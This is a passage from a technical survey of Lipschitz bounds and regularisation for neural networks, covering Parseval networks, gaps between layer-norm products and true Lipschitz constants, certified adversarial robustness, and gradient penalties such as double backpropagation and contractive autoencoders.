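The projection leaves a matrix unchanged if its norm is below λ and scales it down to norm λ if its norm is above λ, whereas spectral normalisation also scales small matrices up. The projection also works with the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, and it limits the Lipschitz constant of a d-layer network to λ^d.

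Gouk and colleagues aimed to improve generalisation. On CIFAR-100, adding the ℓ2 projection to a VGG network with batch normalisation raised its test accuracy from 64.17% to 70.19%. Without batch normalisation or dropout, the gain was only about one percentage point. They designed their experiments to study accuracy, the choice of λ and the interaction with other regularisers, not adversarial attacks or robustness certificates.

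Networks trained under hard limits can fail to fit functions whose Lipschitz constants are within those limits. Gouk and colleagues trained small networks on a slow sine wave with a small, fast ripple added. With λ = 1 the networks did not even capture the slow wave, although its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. They attributed this to how training proceeds under the constraint. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks*, fitted the line y = 50x with spectrally normalised networks. A limit of 50 on the whole network should be enough, but the fit became accurate only at about 100.

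### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, aimed to make classifiers robust. They kept the rows of each hidden layer's weight matrix close to orthonormal, meaning that each row has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. When the rows are exactly orthonormal, all the matrix's singular values equal 1. The right angles are necessary because limiting only the length of each row, as max-norm does, still allows a much larger spectral norm.

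Keeping the rows exactly orthonormal would take too much computation, so they make one small correction after each ordinary update:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The correction changes each singular value s separately, to (1 + β)s − βs³. Values above 1 shrink, values between 0 and 1 grow, and 1 stays the same. Each change is small. On CIFAR-10, β was 0.0003, so a small deviation from 1 would take about 1,150 updates to halve, or roughly three passes over the training images, even if the classification loss never opposed the correction. The paper calls the method a constraint, but it is between a penalty and a constraint, because the update does not guarantee that the norm is at most 1 at any given moment. In the paper's fully connected networks, the singular values still ended up tightly concentrated around 1.

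A residual block normally adds its input x to the result g(x) of a few layers. Parseval networks instead output a weighted average of x and g(x), with learned non-negative weights that add up to 1. If g does not increase distances, neither does the average. Parseval networks also scale down the output of convolutions, because neighbouring positions share input values.

The last layer is an exception. Ordinary weight decay limits it, so the sensitivity of the whole network depends on how tightly weight decay limits that layer's norm.

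Cisse and colleagues justified the approach with an inequality about the average loss under attack. If the whole network has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant Λ, then for the usual cross-entropy loss

average loss under attack ≤ average loss on clean images + √2 · Λ · ε.

This holds for every attack within the budget ε, which no experiment can show. But it concerns an average over all images, and some predictions can still change when the average is low. Cisse and colleagues reported no certificates because they did not combine Λ with the margin on each image. Tsuzuku and colleagues did this a year later.

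### The measured norm and the true norm

A certificate needs the true norm of every layer or an upper bound on it. The quantities these methods compute during training can be smaller than the true norm, for several reasons.

Power iteration approaches a layer's norm from below, so stopping it early can leave a large error. Take a layer with 512 singular values, one equal to 2 and the others equal to 1, and a starting vector with equal components along all the singular vectors. The estimate is 1.04 after one round, 1.41 after two and 1.92 after three, and it doesn't reach 2.00 to two decimals until the fifth. Reusing the vector from the previous training step makes such errors much smaller. In Miyato and colleagues' discriminator, the measured norms mostly stayed within 0.05 of 1, although two layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training. Even a deviation of 0.05 matters for a proof,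 because seven layers with a norm of 1.05 have a product of 1.41, and a certificate that assumed 1 would claim a radius 41% too large. A longer or safer computation, run once after training, can fix this.

A convolutional layer applies the same small kernel at every position of an image. The matrix for the whole operation is enormous, so Yoshida and Miyato, and later Miyato and colleagues, arranged the kernel's weights into a smaller matrix with one row per output channel and measured its spectral norm instead.

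The smaller matrix describes what the layer does to a single patch of the image. Its norm is never larger than the layer's true norm, because placing the patch it stretches most in an otherwise black image gives an image that the layer stretches at least as much. The true norm can be larger because patches overlap. For example, consider a 3 × 3 kernel with one input channel, one output channel and every weight equal to 1/3. The reshaped matrix is a single row of length 1, so spectral normalisation would not change it. But the weights sum to 3, so on a uniformly grey image each output value away from the edges is three times the input value, and the layer's true norm is close to 3.

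Overlap between patches can multiply the norm by at most 3 for a 3 × 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, since each pixel appears in at most nine patches and √9 = 3. For a 4 × 4 kernel that moves two pixels at a time, the limit is 2. Miyato and colleagues' standard discriminator had four convolutional layers of the first kind and three of the second. Even with perfect normalisation, the guaranteed bound on its Lipschitz constant was therefore 3⁴ × 2³ = 648, not 1, though the true constant may have been far lower. The discrepancy in each layer depends on the kernel's weights, and only its upper limit is fixed in advance, although Miyato and colleagues describe it in a footnote as a predefined constant. This hardly matters for training a GAN, but a certificate based on a constant of 1 could be wrong by a large factor.

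There were correct alternatives. Szegedy and colleagues had already given a formula for the true norm in 2013, using the Fourier transform of the kernel. Gouk and colleagues ran power iteration with the convolution itself, which accounts for the step size and the padding at the edges. Cisse and colleagues corrected for the overlap by assuming the worst case, which is safe but can be stricter than necessary.

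Limiting only the weight matrices leaves the multiplier from batch normalisation unconstrained. Gouk and colleagues included this multiplier in their projection, limiting the learned scales using a running average of the variance.

A residual block adds its input x to the output of its layers, g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant of k, the block's constant can be as large as 1 + k. Even with every layer in the block held at a norm of 1, the block can double the distance between two inputs, and twelve blocks in a row can multiply it by up to 4,096. Parseval networks remove this factor by replacing the sum with a weighted average, which changes the architecture.

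All these factors can be computed for a finished network, so certification is still possible. However, a layer norm of 1 in a training log does not by itself bound the network's sensitivity.

### Parseval networks under attack

Cisse and colleagues tested their networks with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. They gave the size of the attack as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 40 dB the perturbation's ℓ2 length is 1% of the image's, and at 33 dB it is about 2.2%. For an image with a typical pixel value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, these are changes of roughly 1.3/255 and 2.9/255 per pixel. Both are well below 8/255, the perturbation limit that later became standard for CIFAR-10.

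The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of wide residual networks, a common type of image classifier. "Orthogonality only" means the blocks still added their inputs instead of averaging them.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | 40 dB | 33 dB | CIFAR-100, clean | 40 dB | 33 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.63 | 76.62 | 67.21 | 79.70 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| Orthogonality only | 95.82 | 78.79 | 61.38 | 81.07 | 49.97 | 32.99 |
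| Full Parseval | 96.28 | 81.76 | 69.10 | 80.72 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| Adversarial training | 95.49 | 86.75 | 84.87 | 79.23 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| Full Parseval and adversarial training | 96.08 | 86.89 | 84.53 | 80.19 | 58.86 | 39.56 |

Full Parseval training improved robustness without reducing clean accuracy, which is unusual for a defence. The largest gain was 11 points, on CIFAR-100 at 40 dB. On CIFAR-10 at 33 dB the gain was under 2 points, and a network trained with orthogonality alone did worse than an ordinary one. Adversarial training was much more effective at that perturbation size. Combining the two methods helped in some cases, but on CIFAR-100 at 33 dB it gave lower accuracy than either method alone. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the gain at 33 dB was at most one point.

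These figures are good evidence that the networks became harder to fool with small one-step perturbations, but they do not establish how many images were safe. A stronger search than this one-step attack might have found more errors within the same budget. Adversarial training also used one-step attacks, so the scores of the networks trained that way may be higher than they would be against other attacks. Finally, the attack spreads its change over all the pixels, within an ℓ∞ budget, whereas Cisse and colleagues were aiming for robustness in ℓ2.

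### Evidence that smaller norms can hurt

*Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2021) later tested the idea with a much stronger attack. Liang and Huang trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, with singular value clipping, and with their own penalty, norm decay. Norm decay adds the average ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm of the layers to the loss, calculated with exact formulas for convolutions that account for padding and step size. Liang and Huang left out Parseval training and other methods that may not regularise the true norm.

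They attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, under an ℓ∞ budget. At 8/255 and 4/255, accuracy was practically zero for all the regularised networks, so they had to lower the budget to 1/255 to see any differences. The table gives accuracy in per cent at that budget for the strongest setting of each method, followed by the best of all sixteen regularised settings.

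| Network | No regularisation | Weight decay | Singular value clipping | ℓ1 norm decay | ℓ∞ norm decay | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 24.5 | 20.0 | 43.2 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 33.6 | 28.6 | 38.2 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 23.2 | 34.3 |

The strongest regularisation reduced robustness in all sixteen cases, sometimes by more than 10 points. Milder settings gave mixed results. Of the 64 regularised networks, 22 were more robust than their unregularised counterparts, none of them RegNets. Liang and Huang give one figure per setting, without the spread between training runs, so differences of about one point may be noise. Clean accuracy often rose, by up to 2.6 points for RegNet, which agrees with the generalisation results of Yoshida and Miyato and of Gouk and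 colleagues.

Liang and Huang offer a possible explanation, which they do not demonstrate, based on the difference between global and local sensitivity. A network with unrestricted weights may be able to stay flat near the images and change steeply elsewhere. Forcing the norms down during training makes this harder, and the network may become less flat near the images to stay accurate, since the loss rewards accuracy. Another possible cause is that smaller weights tend to produce smaller differences between scores. If these margins shrink faster than the local sensitivity does, the network becomes easier to fool.

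They also proved that a network can be robust even if its layers have large norms. Large layers can cancel one another. For instance, a ReLU unit that receives −1,000 times the output of another ReLU unit always returns zero. And whenever images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a network can classify every input within ε of them correctly and still have an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant. Small norms are therefore not necessary for robustness. They are still sufficient when their product is small enough relative to the margin, but the regularised networks evidently did not meet that condition at budgets of 4/255 and above.

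Liang and Huang's last experiment compared the layers of ordinary networks with those of adversarially trained ones, which kept substantial accuracy against perturbations of 8/255. The robust networks' layer norms were about as large or larger, most clearly for ResNet and SENet. Batch normalisation complicates this comparison. Residual networks usually apply it around each convolution, where it can cancel any change in the scale of the weights, but Liang and Huang measured only the norms of the convolutional and fully connected layers. A larger convolution norm in such a network therefore need not mean a more sensitive layer.

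They also attacked a published network by Li and colleagues whose convolutions are exactly orthogonal, so that each has a true ℓ2 norm of at most 1. Its accuracy fell from 72.2% on clean images to 8.4% under an ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255, while the best adversarially trained networks of the time kept about 59.5% under the same attack. However, the constraint limits sensitivity to ℓ2 changes, and on images of this size an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74, so a network can be well protected against ℓ2 perturbations a tenth of that length and still fail this test.

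## Why is the product of layer norms usually too large to certify anything?

The product of correctly computed layer norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary ReLU network. It is tighter than the c√(mn) limit from weight clipping because it uses the norms of the trained weights, but in deep networks it is still far too large. Multiplying the norms assumes that one small change to the input can be stretched as much as possible at every layer, and trained networks seem to fall far short of that.

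### The AlexNet bound

Szegedy and colleagues published the first bounds of this kind, for AlexNet. The five convolutional layers had bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and the three fully connected layers had bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. No single bound is above 11, but their product is about 793,000.

Suppose AlexNet classifies an image correctly with a margin of 10. The certified ℓ2 radius is then

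10 / (√2 × 793,000) ≈ 0.000009.

With pixel values scaled to [0, 1], changing one colour value of one pixel by a single grey level moves the image by 1/255, or 0.0039. That is about 440 times the certified radius, so certifying even this change would require a margin of about 4,400.

Attacks on the same architecture give an upper estimate of the smallest harmful change. Szegedy and colleagues fooled AlexNet on 64 images with an average distortion of 0.0065 per pixel value. A standard AlexNet image has about 150,000 values, so such a change has an ℓ2 length of about 2.5. For a typical image with a margin of 10, the smallest harmful change could therefore be anywhere from 0.000009 to about 2.5.

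The figure of 793,000 covers only the weights. AlexNet also has contrast-normalisation layers, which divide the activations x by (a + ‖x‖²)^γ for constants a and γ. Each contributes a factor of a^−γ, which is about 32 if a = 0.01 and γ = 0.75, but less than 1 if a is greater than 1. The pooling layers keep the largest value in each small window. Szegedy and colleagues count them as a factor of 1, which is correct if the windows do not overlap. AlexNet's windows do overlap, and one value can be the largest in four of them, so each of the three pooling layers can double the distance between two inputs. A valid bound may therefore need another factor of 8.

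### Layers that stretch different directions

The product bound can be too large even in a network without ReLU units. Take two layers that act on two numbers. One layer multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. Together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove that when linear layers together return the input unchanged, the product bound equals the true constant of 1 only if each layer stretches all directions equally.

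In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018), Scaman and Virmaux calculated how much of one layer's greatest stretch can carry over to the next when there are ReLU units between them. Let u be the direction in which a layer's most-stretched signal comes out, and v the direction that the next layer stretches most. The norms multiply in full only if u and v coincide. In a wide layer, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so without ReLU units very little of the stretch would carry over. The units can increase this share, to about 1/π at best, by switching off wherever the entries of u and v have opposite signs.

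If every layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random, the product bound is too large by a factor of at least about π for each set of ReLU units. These factors multiply to about 97 for five layers and 3,000 for eight. Scaman and Virmaux present this as the most one can hope to gain from misalignment between layers. Trained layers usually have several large singular values, and their directions are not independent. Scaman and Virmaux's method, SeqLip, bounds each pair of neighbouring layers under the worst on/off pattern of the units between them. On a trained ten-layer network, it lowered the product bound by a factor of 7.8, compared with about 30,000 in the ideal case of single, random dominant directions.

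### Units that cancel or never respond

Layers with large norms can also cancel each other, as in Liang and Huang's example of a unit that always returns zero. In Kuang and colleagues' version, ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)), the product bound is 10⁶ but the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

The cancellation is easy to see in this example, but in a deeper network it can depend on all the earlier layers. Kuang and colleagues describe a pair of units whose output has a slope of a million while an earlier unit's value lies between two limits, and is constant otherwise. The pair can make the network extremely steep if the earlier value ever enters that interval, and contributes nothing if it never does. To find out which is the case, we need to know which values the earlier unit can take over all inputs, and the layer norms do not contain this information.

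Biases also affect a network's Lipschitz constant, but the product of layer norms ignores them. For example, a network can have 100 hidden units that each compute ReLU(x + b), with output weights of +1 for half of them and −1 for the other half. Both weight matrices have a norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. If every bias b is 1, the units cancel in pairs, so the output is always 0 and so is the Lipschitz constant. If the units with weight +1 have a bias of 1 and the others have a bias of −1, the output rises with a slope of 50 between x = −1 and x = 1, and the Lipschitz constant is 50. Because the weights are the same in both cases, any valid bound that ignores the biases must be at least 50 even when the output is always 0.

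### Rescaled units

Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged.

Rescaling hidden units can greatly change the product bound without changing the function a network computes. Suppose two hidden units each pass on one of two inputs, and all the non-zero weights equal 1. Both weight matrices have a norm of 1, so the product bound is 1. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weight by 1,000 raises the norm of the incoming matrix to 1,000. The norm of the outgoing matrix stays at 1 because the second unit's outgoing weight is still 1. The product bound is now 1,000, although every output, margin and adversarial example is the same. Kuang and colleagues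 note that the same rescaling can make the bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large.

This cause of looseness is the easiest to remove. An optimiser can search for the scaling factors that make the product smallest, and the result is still a valid bound for the original network because rescaling doesn't change the function.

### The cost in expressive power

The obvious response to a large product is to force it down during training. But a small product bound excludes some functions whose true Lipschitz constant is small. Huster and colleagues demonstrate this with the absolute value |x|, whose slope is never steeper than 1. A ReLU network can compute it as

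|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer's weights, 1 and −1, are in separate rows, so its ℓ∞ norm (the largest row sum of absolute values) is 1. The second layer's two weights are in the same row, so its norm is 2. The product bound is therefore 2, twice the true constant.

No other ReLU network can do better in ℓ∞. To prove this, Huster and colleagues measure how much the slope of a function varies along a line. They add the sizes of all the slope's rises and falls to the absolute slopes at the two far ends. For a straight line with slope s, the total is 2|s|. For |x|, the slope rises by 2, from −1 to 1, and the end slopes each have size 1, so the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

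Passing a function through a ReLU never raises its score. The score of a weighted sum of functions is at most the sum of their scores, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Each layer can therefore multiply the highest score by at most the layer's ℓ∞ norm, so a network with a product bound of k has a score of at most 2k. Since |x| has a score of 4, any network that computes it must have a product bound of at least 2.

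Functions that bend more often have higher scores. Each full wave of sin(x) moves the slope from 1 to −1 and back, which adds 4. A network that closely follows ten waves therefore needs a product bound of about 20, although the slope never exceeds 1. A radius certified from this bound would be about 20 times too small.

A robust classifier may need many such bends. Huster and colleagues construct one for two classes that rises to a peak at each training image of one class, dips at each image of the other, and is flat elsewhere. If images of different classes are always more than c apart, a slope of 2/c is enough, and the classifier is provably robust at every training image up to a distance of c/2. On MNIST, 95% of images are at least 4.06 from the nearest image of another class in ℓ2, which would allow a certified radius of about 2. They expect this classifier to do badly on new images,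 but use it to argue that the Lipschitz approach permits large certificates on the training data and that the method of computing the bound prevents this.

They also claim that their limit carries over to ℓ2 because the ℓ2 norm of a matrix never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. That inequality is false in general. For example, a matrix with a single column (1, 1) has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of √2.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) covers networks with one output, weight matrices with spectral norms of at most 1, and activations that never decrease and never have a slope above 1, such as ReLU. It shows that such a network is linear if its gradient has ℓ2 length 1 almost everywhere. No layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes backwards, so to end with length 1 it must keep its full length at every layer. A ReLU layer achieves this only if every unit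 that affects the output is switched on, and a network whose units are always on is linear. The absolute value has a slope of size 1 everywhere except at 0 but is not linear, so these networks cannot represent it.

This theorem rules out a product bound of 1 for |x| but does not give the smallest possible bound. For one hidden layer, the smallest is 2 again. Far to the right, only units with positive incoming weights are active, and their contributions to the slope must add up to 1, while far to the left, only units with negative incoming weights are active, and their contributions must add up to −1. The absolute contributions of all the units therefore total at least 2, and the product of the two layers' ℓ2 norms cannot be smaller than that total.

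Anil and colleagues observed the same conflict in training. As they tightened the limit on the Lipschitz constant, more units stayed active in their ReLU networks, and the networks lost some of their ability to compute non-linear functions. Other activation functions avoid this problem, and later certified methods used them.

To test how the limit affects certificates, Huster and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalised the product of its two layer norms, in separate experiments for ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The penalty let them certify larger perturbations. As they strengthened it, accuracy on unchanged images fell, and eventually the certificates stopped improving too. The same happened on the training images, so the network was underfitting. Adding layers helped only slightly in ℓ2, and the deeper networks were hard to train in ℓ∞.

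They then replaced the penalty with an existing bound that treats both layers together. This bound is the largest norm of W₂·diag(s)·W₁ over all on/off patterns s of the hidden units, where diag(s) removes the units that are off. For |x|, the slope is 1 with only the first unit on, −1 with only the second on, and 0 with both on, so the bound gives the correct value of 1. On MNIST, it also produced better certificates than the product. Along at least one line through the input space, the trained network bent more than any network with the same product bound could, which suggests that the gain came from the wider choice of functions.

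The paired bound can still be too high because it includes on/off patterns that no input produces. The function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) is flat between −1 and 1 and has a slope of 1 on either side. The paired bound is 2, which would be the slope if both units were on. But the first unit is on only when x > 1 and the second only when x < −1, so they are never on together.

### Why not compute the exact constant?

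For a fixed on/off pattern of its hidden units, a ReLU network is linear, and its steepness is the norm of a matrix. The exact Lipschitz constant is the largest such norm over all the patterns that some input produces. A network with 500 hidden units has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible patterns. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that checking every pattern takes time exponential in the number of units. Even checking them all gives only an upper bound, because some of the patterns never occur.

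A better algorithm is unlikely to solve the problem in general. Scaman and Virmaux proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is at most a given number. A polynomial-time algorithm for this decision would also yield one for a large class of problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. Their proof starts from the NP-hard problem of maximising a certain quadratic function over the corners of a high-dimensional cube. They choose the network's weights so that each corner corresponds to an on/off pattern of the ReLUs, and the function's value at that corner gives the network's steepness under that pattern.

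NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so exact methods can still finish on small networks, but their running time can grow exponentially. If the network has only two or three inputs, one can evaluate the gradient on a fine grid. This is impossible for images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

Several bounds lie between the exact constant and the product, which Pintore and Després call the "worst bound". One of them, due to Combettes and Pesquet, has a simple form for one hidden layer:

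½ · (‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖).

The bound comes from writing each unit's slope, which is between 0 and 1, as ½ plus a remainder of size at most ½. The constant ½ gives the first term, in which the layers can cancel, and the remainder gives the second. For |x|, W₂W₁ = 1 − 1 = 0, so the bound is ½ · (0 + 2) = 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant.

With more layers, the formula averages over all the ways of grouping neighbouring matrices, and one of the terms is always the full product of layer norms. An eight-layer network has 2⁷ = 128 terms, so the bound can be at most 128 times smaller than that product. If AlexNet's other layers did not worsen the bound, it would fall from 793,000 to 6,200 at best. With a margin of 10, the certified radius would be 0.0011, which is less than a third of one grey level in one colour value.

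### What semidefinite programming gains

The product bound uses only the fact that a ReLU never increases the size of a change. It therefore allows for the possibility that an increase in a unit's input reduces its output, which cannot happen. If the input of a unit changes by p and its output by q, then q has the same sign as p, or is zero, and is no larger in size. One inequality expresses both facts:

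q · (q − p) ≤ 0.

For the network ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), the ℓ2 product bound is √13 × √2, or about 5.1. If each unit could have any slope from −1 to 1, the network's slope could be as steep as 3 + 2 = 5. ReLU slopes are between 0 and 1, so it can be no steeper than 3. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, because both units switch on at x = 0 and the slope from there is 3 − 2 = 1. But if a bias made the second unit switch on later than the first, the slope would be 3 in between, so no method that ignores biases can give a valid bound below 3.

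Semidefinite programming applies this inequality to all the units at once, giving each inequality a non-negative weight and searching for the weights that prove the smallest bound on the whole network. The proof is valid if a matrix built from these weights has no negative eigenvalues. Standard solvers can handle this condition in polynomial time, but the computing time rises steeply with the size of the network. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, uses one large matrix for the whole network. ECLipsE, a 2024 method by Xu and Sivaranjani, works through the network layer by layer. It adapts the measure of distance to each layer so that directions the next layers shrink count for less.

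Kuang and colleagues compared ECLipsE with the product bound on an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to at least 97% test accuracy.

| Method | Bound on L | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 26.78 | not reported |
| Product after rescaling the units | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Compared with the plain product, ECLipsE increases every certified radius by about 50%. Rescaling alone reduces L by slightly more than half as much, in about a ninth of the time. Kuang and colleagues add that in other settings, such as after training with an adaptive optimiser, the two methods give almost the same bound. The comparison covers one small network, whose product bound was already modest. Kuang and colleagues expected LipSDP to take several times longer than ECLipsE even on this network, and AlexNet has hundreds of times as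 many weights.

ECLipsE and LipSDP both ignore biases and may include on/off patterns that no input can produce. So they would return the same value for both networks in the 100-unit example, even though one has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and the other 50.

### How loose is the bound in practice?

The norm of the gradient at any input is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so searching for steep points can show how far the product could exceed the true constant. Scaman and Virmaux trained fully connected networks on data with two-dimensional inputs, where a grid search comes close to the true constant.

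| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Product ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

As depth increased from four layers to ten, the steepest slope found on the grid rose less than threefold, while the product of layer norms rose almost 600-fold. The SeqLip bound also grows with depth, but the growth starts later.

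In convolutional networks trained on MNIST, the product bound similarly rose from 174 with four layers to 4.5 million with ten, while the steepest slope found by a randomised search rose from 25.5 to 107.8. The true constants may be considerably higher, because a grid search is impossible with this many inputs and the randomised search had often missed the steepest points in the two-input networks. For AlexNet, with different weights from those used by Szegedy and colleagues, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product bound of 36 million and a SeqLip estimate of 5.5 million. They did not establish how close either value is to the true constant.

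Random networks show that depth alone can produce a gap between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant. At the start of training, a common choice of random weights keeps a typical signal about the same length from layer to layer, because the ReLU units offset the growth caused by the weights. But a wide square layer can stretch a signal by a factor of up to about 2.8, and the product bound multiplies these maximum factors. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) proved in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* that the true constant of sufficiently wide networks of this kind, without biases, grows only like √(1 + ln L), where L is the number of hidden layers. Going from 10 hidden layers to 50 raises this expression by 22% but multiplies the product bound by about 10¹⁸.

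Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared both kinds of bound on much larger trained networks. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the product bound was about 10²⁷ before training. In their plots of training on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs, the product bound exceeded the steepest gradient they measured by up to about 40 orders of magnitude, an average factor of about 6 for each of the 50 layers. Standard vision transformers have no product bound because of their attention layers.

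Khromov and Singh argue that the steepest measured gradient is much closer to the Lipschitz constant than the product is. In a toy problem with two inputs, the steepest gradient at the training points was 136. Checking a million points across the whole input region raised this only to 144, while the product bound was 389. For ResNet18, a smaller network, they took the 1,000 images where the gradient was steepest and blended them into a million new ones. This produced steeper gradients, but by less than a factor of two.

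This is reasonable evidence that the product bound greatly exaggerates how sensitive these networks are near ordinary images. It cannot replace L in the certificate, because the certificate needs an upper bound. An ImageNet picture in these experiments has 150,528 values, and an attacker can look for a direction in which the output changes sharply but which no blend of photographs contains.

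## How do gradient penalties work, and what did they achieve?

A gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the input gradient at each training point. It targets the gradient directly instead of the weights, which makes sense because gradients measured near real images are far smaller than the product of layer norms. Researchers introduced the idea in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on new data, and applied it to adversarial examples about twenty years later. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) used it to bring an ImageNet classifier's accuracy under strong attacks within five points of that achieved by adversarial training.

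### Double backpropagation

In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), Drucker and Le Cun trained character-recognition networks with an extra loss term that discourages the output from changing when the input changes slightly. They called the algorithm double backpropagation and returned to it in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992). They wanted the networks to generalise, so that a new image of a letter would get the same answer as the slightly different training images.

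If ℓ(x) is the loss on a training image x, the objective for that image is

ℓ(x) + λ · ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖₂²,

where ∇ₓℓ(x) is the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and Le Cun used a squared error for ℓ, and later work mostly uses cross-entropy.

Ordinary training runs the network forward to compute the loss and backward to find how the loss depends on each weight. Double backpropagation takes more work:

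1. Run the network forward to compute ℓ(x).
2. Run backward to the input to obtain g = ∇ₓℓ(x).
3. Add λ‖g‖₂² to the loss.
4. Differentiate the sum with respect to the weights. The weights also entered the calculation of g, so this step has to go back through the first backward pass as well as the forward one.

The last step involves second derivatives, because it measures how the slope with respect to the pixels changes when a weight changes. The software computes only the product of the second-derivative matrix with g, which takes a few extra passes through the network. This avoids building the full matrix, which would be enormous.

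A network with one weight, output wx and loss ½(wx − y)² illustrates the effect. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is g = w(wx − y). With w = 3, x = 1 and y = 2, the error is 1, g is 3 and the penalty λg² is 9 at λ = 1. The derivative with respect to w is 1 for the loss and 24 for the penalty, so the penalty dominates the update and pulls w down. At w = 2, the error and the penalty are both zero, although the output still changes twice as fast as the input. A small gradient of the loss with respect to the input can therefore result from either a flat function or a good fit.

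### Contractive autoencoders

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a list of hidden values, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from them. In *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011) penalised the encoder's sensitivity to its input. Their penalty was the sum of the squared derivatives of every hidden value hᵢ with respect to every pixel xⱼ, which is the squared Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian J, written ‖J‖_F². Minimising the penalty alone would make the hidden values constant, but the decoder can't reconstruct different images from identical hidden values. Rifai and colleagues expected that minimising the penalty and the reconstruction error together would keep the encoder responsive to the ways training images differ from one another, and insensitive to most other changes.

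Their encoder had one layer of sigmoid units, whose values lie between 0 and 1. For such a layer the penalty has a simple formula,

‖J‖_F² = Σᵢ (hᵢ(1 − hᵢ))² · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ²,

so training needs no second backward pass. The sum over j is ordinary weight decay. The factor in front of it depends on the image, and it is tiny when a unit is saturated, meaning close to 0 or 1. It is 0.0625 at h = 0.5 and about 28 times smaller at h = 0.05. Training can therefore lower the penalty without shrinking the weights at all. On MNIST, 86% of the contractive autoencoder's units were saturated on an average image, compared with 13% under weight decay.

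Rifai and colleagues used the trained encoders as starting points for classifiers. On MNIST, the contractive autoencoder gave a test error of 1.14%, compared with 1.78% for a plain autoencoder and 1.68% for one with weight decay. An autoencoder trained to remove Gaussian noise did almost as well, at 1.18%. On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the error was 47.9% with the contractive penalty and 55.5% without it. No one had yet described adversarial examples, and the experiments included no attacks.

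They also measured contraction away from the training images. They took an image and a random point at distance r from it, and divided the distance between the two encodings by r. They remarked that a contraction of the same strength at every distance would be useless, because it would only rescale the encoding. They averaged the ratio over random directions, so it gives little information about the worst direction. A follow-up, *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder*, describes the Jacobian penalty as protection against "tiny corruption" and adds a penalty on second derivatives to extend the protection further from each sample.

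### Which derivative to penalise

In a classifier, the penalty can apply to the gradient of the loss, to the Jacobian of all the scores, or to the Jacobian of each layer.

The gradient of the loss with respect to an image, ∇ₓℓ, is a single vector that can be used to estimate the effect of an attack. A small change δ to the image raises the loss by about ∇ₓℓ · δ. If δ can change each pixel by at most ε, the loss rises most when every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. The rise is then about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, ε‖∇ₓℓ‖₁. If the ℓ2 norm of δ is limited to ε instead, the largest rise is about ε‖∇ₓℓ‖₂. A penalty on the gradient's ℓ1 norm therefore suits defence against an ℓ∞ attacker, and a penalty on its ℓ2 norm suits defence against an ℓ2 attacker, as long as the changes are small enough for the linear estimate to hold.

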